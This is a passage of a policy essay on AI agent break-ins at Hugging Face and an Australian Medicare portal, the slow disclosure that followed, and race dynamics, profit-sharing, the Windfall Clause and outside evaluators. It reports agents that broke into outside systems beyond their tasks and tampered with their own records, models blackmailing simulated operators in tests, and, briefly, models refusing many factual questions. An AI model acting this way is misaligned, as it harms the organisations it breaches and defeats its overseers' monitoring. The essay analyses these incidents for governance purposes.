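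The investigators had better access than most outsiders get. They spent six days at OpenAI, which shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions, but admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they edited the report. They did not examine the agents' first message board, from the training runs in May, or OpenAI's planned fixes, so outsiders have to rely on the company for information about both.

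### The other incidents

While OpenAI was investigating Hugging Face, it was also searching billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. In one of them, an agent researching medical spending had failed to get unpublished data from one Australian government website and had then broken into another, a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent copied internal files and unpublished statistics, but the government believes it did not reach any personal data.

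Documents given to Australia's parliament show how slowly news of the Medicare break-in travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to date the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face, which it called a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It didn't tell Australia about Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

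The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI had taken about eight weeks to notice the break-in and four more to report it, and the government took another two to announce it. If a leading developer is only a month ahead of its rivals, as CA23 predicts, they could reach its present capability well before a warning this slow reached the public.

OpenAI may have needed some of those four weeks to establish what had happened, but it had connected its agents to Hugging Face within a day of the alert and told the company immediately. It also had easier ways to reach the Australian government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

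Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, and Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. According to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, and Google confirmed this only after a press report.

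| Case | When it happened | When it came out | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim detected it and went public |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 10 September to the government; 23 September to the public | OpenAI searched its records, and the prime minister later announced it |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | Anthropic announced it, nine days after OpenAI's admission |
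| Three companies (Google) | May | September | A press report |

The companies responsible didn't disclose any of these cases quickly, and the victim or the press exposed two of them first. The list also leaves out any break-in that neither the developer nor the victim has noticed. This can easily happen. In the Medicare case, the Australian government had not detected the agent either.

### What changed afterwards

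The most definite results were technical. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaws OpenAI's agents had used, and helped it test the repairs. OpenAI also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they used tools in training or testing. It calculated that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Other developers can adopt these measures without first having a break-in.

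The news also prompted a rival, Anthropic, to check its records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face break-in. It found no similar break-ins on Australian sites.

OpenAI seems to have become quicker to report. At the same hearing, Jason Kwon, its strategy chief, apologised for the Medicare breach and said the company's response had not been good enough. He said new real-time alarms had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than four weeks, although it came after a prime minister had publicly rebuked the company.

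Governments paid attention, but they have been slower to act. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council. Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in the same city that day, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes. The briefing didn't oblige anyone to act, but Australia ordered a review of the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. A voluntary White House accord and Amodei's essay calling for slower AI progress also came in September, but it is hard to know how much the break-ins had to do with either.

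It is also unclear whether a warning can make anyone slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for a few weeks, which is roughly what Karnofsky would have hoped for. But both had just found their own agents breaking into other organisations, so they weren't simply reacting to somebody else's warning. OpenAI also restarted its largest planned training run two days after publishing its report on Hugging Face.

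Fixes made after a warning can also run into the Lance Armstrong problem. In his Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagined an executive citing a chart of falling incidents as proof of safety, when the systems may only have become better at avoiding detection.

OpenAI's response carries some of this risk. It is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and it can now cite Astra's clean record around the honeypot. It has also isolated its sandboxes better and added monitoring, which can help even if the training has only taught the models to hide. The monitoring is less dependable than the isolation because it relies partly on agents' written reasoning, and the agents in July were already trying to tamper with their records. A more capable group of agents might leave investigators much less to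 find. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Is a warning just an advertisement?

When a company warns the world that its product is dangerous, it also tells customers that the product is powerful. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models could find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. In the same post, it invited security teams to apply for access to the models, so a cynical reader could take the whole post as a sales pitch.

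In *What AI companies can do today to help*, also on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggested a test for decisions that a company presents as good for humanity. He asks whether the same decision would make sense if the company only wanted to sell its products. The invitation to security teams clearly would. The August report is harder to explain this way, because in it OpenAI described alerts its staff had missed and a test they had chosen not to stop. Admitting responsibility was also legally risky. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement and might not withdraw its complaint.

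A warning is generally more convincing if it would be hard to fake. A developer gives up almost nothing by calling its model frightening, but much more by delaying a product or giving outsiders a thousand transcripts of agents ignoring their instructions. Sometimes readers don't have to trust the company, because another organization has its own evidence. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and the stolen credentials that OpenAI found matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

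A sincere warning can still do harm by encouraging others to race. Karnofsky himself worried about this in 2023. He thought people would struggle to understand the subtler risks but would easily grasp that AI was powerful and scary, and would conclude that people like themselves should be the ones to build it. He generally preferred AI companies to put out fewer impressive demonstrations, and he didn't think they should try to get governments to pay more attention to AI.

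This fits awkwardly with his proposal that a careful project should warn the whole world, though less so if the warning is about a loss of control. A report that an AI system hacked the wrong company gives a rival a reason to hesitate before building one, while a demonstration that it can hack shows the rival what it could gain. One event can do both, as the Hugging Face incident did.

Some people did conclude that they needed more AI. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and several commenters on its post discussed which model a smaller business could afford to run. Australian ministers reacted similarly. Marles said that the country could not run away from AI, and that one of the review's central recommendations was to engage with the leading developers. Both responses are reasonable, since defenders need good tools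 and governments need to know what developers are doing, but people who react this way are not asking anyone to slow down.

Still, the worry about hype is a weaker reason for silence than it was in 2023. Karnofsky argued then that it wasn't too late to avoid hype, because public attention moves on quickly and investment had plenty of room to grow. By the summer of 2026, AISI was publishing how well each leading model could break into a simulated network. Rivals therefore learned little new from Hugging Face about what AI could do, but they learned a great deal about what could go wrong in a test. A developer can also reduce the danger by publishing what its safeguards missed and leaving out the details of the attack. The case for staying quiet is stronger when a developer discovers an ability that nobody else knows is possible. It could then warn governments and the other leading developers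 privately, although the public couldn't check whether any of them had listened.

### A choice or a duty

When the Medicare breach happened, the developer could decide whether to report it, when, and to whom. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. If reporting is voluntary, a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds gets bad headlines and looks less safe than a rival that never searches. A law that applies to every company reduces this disadvantage, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic a good reason to want one.

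Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the Australian review's recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted the recommendation, but that commits it only to considering a reporting requirement, and it hasn't said what the deadline for companies would be.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering the Medicare breach, Australia would have known by mid-August. But the rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, and it might have lengthened them, because a company that faces penalties for what it finds has less reason to look. Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would help, but requiring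 developers to monitor their agents and search their records would help more.

The law also has to define an incident. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about 630 times per million tasks in Astra's ordinary coding work. If developers had to report every such case, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Unauthorised access to somebody else's computer is a much better trigger, and it would have covered every case in the table. It would miss an agent that tried to deceive its developer without leaving the company's own systems, although such deception might be a more important sign of danger. Developers could report severe deception immediately and other cases in regular summaries.

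A legal notice is unlikely to be as informative as the reports on Hugging Face. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A duty to report could get those facts to the victim and the government within days, with the fuller investigation to follow. For that investigation to be independent, someone other than the developer must decide which dates it covers and what the public can read.

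## Could a leader pay its rivals to be careful?

A developer can carry on despite a warning, and it has good reason to if it expects its rivals to carry on too. A leader could change this by buying its rivals, or by sharing its profits with them in return for visibility and control, as Karnofsky proposed.

Sharing profits weakens the motive to race because the loser still earns money. If the winner takes everything, a company may accept a higher risk of disaster for a better chance of coming first. When profits are shared, it gains less by winning but still loses everything in a disaster, so it has less reason to take that risk.

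### A worked example

Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 100 (an invented number), and a disaster would leave both with nothing. Each can be careful or hasty.

- If both are careful, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. Each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5.
- If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time and the risk rises to 20%. The hasty firm expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and the careful firm expects 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16.
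- If both are hasty, they have equal chances again but the risk is 35%. Each expects 0.5 × 0.65 × 100 = 32.5.

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by being hasty whatever the other does. Against a careful rival, a hasty firm expects 64 instead of 47.5, and against a hasty rival it expects 32.5 instead of 16. Both firms therefore choose haste and expect 32.5 each, although each would expect 47.5 if both were careful.

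Now suppose the winner has to give the loser a share *s* of the prize. If both firms make the same choice, their expected payoffs don't change, because each is as likely to pay as to receive. But if only one firm is hasty, it expects 80 × [0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s*], or 64 − 48*s*, and its careful rival expects 80 × [0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.8*s*], or 16 + 48*s*.

If its rival is careful, a firm does better by being careful too when 47.5 is more than 64 − 48*s*. If its rival is hasty, the firm does better by being careful when 16 + 48*s* is more than 32.5. With these numbers, both conditions simplify to *s* > 16.5/48, or about 34%. Above that share, each firm does better by being careful even if it expects the other to be hasty. The firms have to trust that the winner will pay, but they don't have to trust each other's intentions.

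The share they need depends heavily on how much speed they give up by being careful. If a hasty firm won only 60% of the time against a careful one, a share of just over 3% would be enough. Research that makes safety measures slow firms down less therefore reduces the share they need.

Karnofsky had a clear leader in mind, not two equal firms. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100, unless a disaster leaves both firms with nothing. If both are careful, the leader has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so the leader expects 85.5 and its rival 9.5. If the rival is hasty, its chance of winning rises to 30% and the risk of disaster to 20%, so the rival expects 24 and the leader 56. Haste therefore raises the rival's expected winnings by 14.5 and lowers the leader's by 29.5. Even a leader that cared only about money would benefit from paying the rival an amount between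 those two figures to be careful.

### How rivals and information change the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *p* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *p* wins, so being safer slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *p* and causes a disaster otherwise. If μ is large, capability matters more and a team gains little by reducing safety.

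Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity", written *e*, for how much a team minds losing to another team. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *p*, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping below *p* − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be at most *p* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*p* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *p* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if its lead is at least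 *e*. With a lead of 0.3, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 30% to 60%, the same increase as doubling the lead would bring.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
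|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, which is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They found an exception when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

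The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because a deal for visibility would show the leader exactly how close its rivals are. Inspection without payment could therefore increase the danger. If the deal also shares profits, it lowers enmity between the teams, which can outweigh the harm from that knowledge.

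If the loser of a two-team race would otherwise get nothing, the winner can halve the enmity between the teams by giving the loser a third of the prize. The winner keeps two-thirds, so losing is worth half as much as winning. With five teams, the winner would have to give away two-thirds of the prize, keeping one-third and giving each of the four losers one-sixth. A leader with many rivals therefore has to give up much more for the same effect.

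The model also implies that a leader far enough ahead will choose full safety without any deal. This result depends on the model's assumption that all teams know and agree on the risk and can remove it by slowing down. Real developers disagree about the danger and don't know how to remove all of it.

### What each kind of deal involves

The leader could make several kinds of deal with a rival, which differ mostly in how much control the rival gives up. Competition law may forbid some of them.

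| Deal | What the rival gives up | How to check compliance | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Its independence, models and computers | The leader's managers run the project | The leader dismisses staff, or sues sellers who kept secrets |
| Merger | Sole control of its work | A joint board oversees both teams | The two sides fight it out on the board |
| Minority stake | Some profit, and perhaps a board seat | Accounts, plus any inspection rights in the contract | The investor sues or sells its stake |
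| Profit share for visibility and control | The freedom to train or deploy systems as it likes | Inspections, computing records and agreed tests | The leader stops paying and asks a court to intervene |
| Windfall Clause | Part of any extreme profits, which goes to the public | Accounts, compared with world output | The organisation that should receive the money sues |

An acquisition gives the leader the most control, but the seller could keep a copy of its trained models, which are files. A merger may be easier to agree on because neither side has to hand control to the other, but the more careful side can be overruled on the joint board. Both deals also leave fewer independent companies able to notice if the combined company becomes careless.

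The effect of a minority stake depends on which company holds it. When the leader buys part of a rival, it loses less if the rival wins, but the rival has as much reason to race as before and more money to do it with. To weaken the rival's motive, the leader has to give the rival shares in the leader's own business, a possibility Karnofsky mentioned in the Magma scenario. Shares also give the rival more reason than cash to avoid a disaster, because they become worthless if one destroys the leader's business.

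If the leader gives a rival a share of its profits in return for visibility and control, the rival stays independent, so this kind of deal depends most on good checks. An inspector would need to know what the rival is training, on which computers, and how the resulting systems behave. Karnofsky speculated that AI chips could let another company monitor how their owner uses them, or even shut them down. He also suggested that companies could protect trade secrets by letting each other's AI systems inspect their work and report only signs of danger. But a rival could still do dangerous work on computers it hadn't declared. An inspector from a competitor would also need much longer than Apollo had with Astra, because the company being inspected would have more to hide.

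Stopping the payments does little to punish a rival that has just won the race. Suppose the agreed share is 40% in the example with two equal firms. If the winner always pays, a firm that is hasty while the other is careful expects 44.8, less than the 47.5 it would get by being careful. But if it can refuse to pay when it wins and still collect when it loses, it expects 70.4. The penalty therefore has to come before anyone wins. For example, the rival could leave a large deposit with a third party, or the leader could have the technical means to stop a forbidden training run.

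### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. In its illustrative version, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output. It gives away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

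O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, or about 1.8% of expected world output. It would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. A company with a 1% chance of earning that much every year from 2060 onwards will probably never have to pay, so they put the cost of its promise at only about $650 million in today's terms.

Under a windfall clause, the money goes to the public instead of to rivals, and nobody gets the right to inspect or stop anything. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the wealth from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and finds that it could also make the race safer. A company that values the causes receiving the money loses less when a rival wins, because the rival must then donate.

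The effect depends on how much the firms value those causes. In the example with two equal firms, suppose the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize, and each firm values a dollar of donations as much as *v* dollars of its own profit. If its rival is careful, being careful is worth 47.5(1 − *t*) + 95*vt* to a firm, and rushing is worth 64(1 − *t*) + 80*vt*. If the firms value donations half as much as their own profits, being careful is the better choice once the winner gives away about 69%. If they value donations as much as their own profits, the winner still has to give away more than 52%. If they don't value donations at all, no pledge short of the whole prize makes being careful the better choice.

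The brackets suggested by O'Keefe and colleagues always take less than half of a company's profits, so they wouldn't be enough in this example. Bova and colleagues consider much larger pledges. The race they treat as typical has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a 23% chance of disaster. Both firms would do better in that race by pledging the entire windfall, if they value the donations at about 60% or more of their own profits. A firm that will give everything away has no reason to endanger the world to win. Bova and colleagues also found that firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous.

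Even a leader that knows it is ahead may want to sign a pledge to donate part of the prize. Suppose it would otherwise choose a safety level of 60%, and values a donated dollar 60% as much as a dollar of its own profit. If every firm pledges to donate 53% of the prize, the leader can choose full safety without its rival trying to overtake it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79, even after the donation.

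Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause as they learned where they stood in the race. But they assume the race is still going on. Once a company has won safely, it no longer needs the clause, and keeping its promise only costs it money. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such a company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving shares in the company to the organisations that distribute the money, along with access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. The shares look more useful, because those organisations could own them before the company became so powerful.

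The two groups also disagree about when companies would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues want them to sign early, before anyone has a clear prospect of enormous profits and the promise becomes expensive. Bova and colleagues find that companies are often more willing to sign later. The main difference is that Bova and colleagues count how a company benefits from avoiding a disaster. A company that doesn't believe in the danger sees no such benefit, so O'Keefe and colleagues are probably right about such a company.

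### Holdouts, newcomers, governments and staff

One rival that refuses to join can undo a deal among the others. Bova and colleagues suggest that the Windfall Clause take effect only if every competitor signs. That way no company loses by signing first, but any one company can block the agreement. If the leader makes separate deals instead, the last rival without one can ask for the largest payment, because it is racing against companies that have agreed to be careful.

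A company that signs may also have more trouble raising money. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer companies that hadn't promised to give away their profits. They propose that the company donate shares in itself instead of cash, and that it be allowed to sell new shares with a stronger claim on the profits. They admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create bad incentives.

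Offering payment could attract new rivals. In the example with a clear leader, a rival could demand at least 14.5 to be careful. If becoming a credible threat costs less than that, people will found companies in order to sell them. Six such rivals would demand at least 87, more than the 85.5 the leader expected to earn with only one careful rival. Refusing to pay any company founded after a certain date would discourage people who only want a payout, but it would leave the leader without a deal if a latecomer became dangerous for other reasons.

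Governments are harder to persuade with money. A government that wants AI for its armed forces, or fears what a hostile country will do with it, won't give AI up for a share of a company's profits. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but their model excludes this case. A government might accept inspection if it could inspect the other side in return. Karnofsky compared this to the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets countries make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. But governments would have to make that agreement, and a company could at most help develop the inspection methods.

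Buying a company doesn't stop its staff from leaving to start another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A buyer can make leaving expensive by paying staff in shares that they receive over several years, but this can also give the company power over what they say publicly. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes agreements under which departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public.

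A profit share could silence whole companies in the same way. A rival that receives part of the leader's profits loses money if it reveals that the leader's systems are dangerous, yet it may be one of the few organisations able to recognise the danger. The contract should therefore let both sides report dangers without losing any money they are owed.

### Do the rivals want to slow down?

Most of these calculations assume that everyone fears a disaster. Karnofsky had already written in his playbook that most people pushing AI forward didn't believe in the danger or didn't care about it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the idea that the race is mainly a coordination failure in which everyone would rather go slower but fears falling behind. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would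 be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

Karnofsky compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where fighting back isn't a betrayal because the tigers were never going to cooperate. He expected that AI development would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies.

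Wiblin suggested that the coordination story might have been truer around 2019 to 2021, when there were fewer leading developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed up to a point, but thought that even then a withdrawal by worried people would have had only a moderate effect. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might be more worried than they admit. Karnofsky said he knew a fair amount about what the main players say in private, and would be embarrassed if they all secretly wanted to slow down. He would be especially surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers in China did. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, and his conclusion supports his employer's decision to keep racing.

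If Karnofsky is right, a simple agreement to share profits will fail. In the example with two equal firms, suppose one of them thinks there is no risk of disaster. It expects 50 if both are careful and 80 − 60*s* if it alone is hasty. It expects more from being careful only if *s* is more than 50%, which means it would have to get more for losing than for winning.

The best reply to Karnofsky's objection is that a rival doesn't have to share the leader's fears to accept its money. A rival that sees no risk gives up an expected 30 by being careful, so it should accept any larger payment. If the rival is hasty, a careful leader who believes in the risk expects 16 instead of 47.5, so the leader should be willing to pay up to 31.5 to prevent that. Any payment between 30 and 31.5 would therefore suit both. If the rival shared the leader's view of the risk, it would accept anything above 16.5.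 Their disagreement makes a deal more expensive but doesn't rule it out, at least with a rival that mainly wants money. A rival that wants to be the first to build superhuman AI may refuse any payment.

Karnofsky's knowledge of other developers is also better evidence about whether they would slow down for free than about what they would agree to if paid. Saunders argues that companies should at least try to negotiate, since trying requires little compared with racing and not trying guarantees failure. He says this even though he thought OpenAI's promise to cooperate was mostly unrealistic. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead.

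In the interview, Karnofsky put more hope in safety measures so cheap that rivals would adopt them without payment. He compared this to campaigns that persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which worked because the change cost the companies little. But he thinks such measures can only improve the situation, and that getting the risk really low will require governments to make every developer follow the same rules.

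## What deals have been made, and what does competition law allow?

No leading AI company is publicly known to have paid a rival to be careful. These companies have come closest with a promise OpenAI made in 2018, a merger proposal that failed within days, and agreements to test each other's models, share information and let in outside evaluators. Going much further could be illegal, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete.

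### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

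This promise is more generous than anything on Karnofsky's list, since the other project would get OpenAI's help without paying for it. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the project was careful enough, had the right values, and was close enough to qualify. The promise also covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does. If the two were level, OpenAI could keep racing without breaking the promise, even though stopping would help most in a close race.

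OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause as one way the company had tried to give itself the right incentives. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles imply that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

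### The merger that didn't happen

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who was back within a week. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and to consider merging Anthropic with OpenAI, and that Amodei had declined both. Ilya Sutskever, who was then on the board, later testified that the merger talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

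This is hard to count as a safety deal, because the board was looking for a chief executive during a crisis. But it illustrates the risk that a company's staff will leave, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more successfully in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

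Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 was at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests, including some about drugs and bioweapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. They made few mistakes as a result, whereas OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

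Swapping tests is useful and takes few resources, but customers were already using these models, and neither company saw how the other trained its models. Each company therefore learned a little about the other but gained no control over it. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests.

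The companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about flaws in their safeguards, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. Outsiders can't see what the members share, so it is hard to judge how well this works. The sharing also depends on a member noticing the danger first, as a public warning does.

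### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He was writing on 12 September 2026, two months after the break-in, and was worried both by it and by how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he didn't want to halt training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

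His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
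3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only "Dario is right".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for METR's work at Anthropic differ considerably from those for Apollo's work at OpenAI.

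| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI; the company must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
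| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms come close to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

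OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

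The work is still valuable. Apollo will look at whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

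METR now works inside both companies, which could matter more than the terms of either agreement. If the companies ever commit to the same limits, METR could check both without passing one company's secrets to the other. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic already withholds its model architecture from evaluators, partly because they may also work for other companies. But METR can only report what it finds and cannot stop a training run.

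The companies have made less progress on the second step. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that by mid-September the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and were working on an industry standards body. They have not announced an agreement to slow down. Amodei said in a late November post, reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic made that decision on its own, without any promise from its rivals in return.

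### Ordinary business

AI companies make many deals with each other that have little to do with safety. Google has invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI developer, Google DeepMind. Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest backer, and by April 2024 it had also invested in the French developer Mistral and hired most of the staff of another start-up, Inflection (Bloomberg, *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers*, 2024). In 2026 SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor, and Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face.

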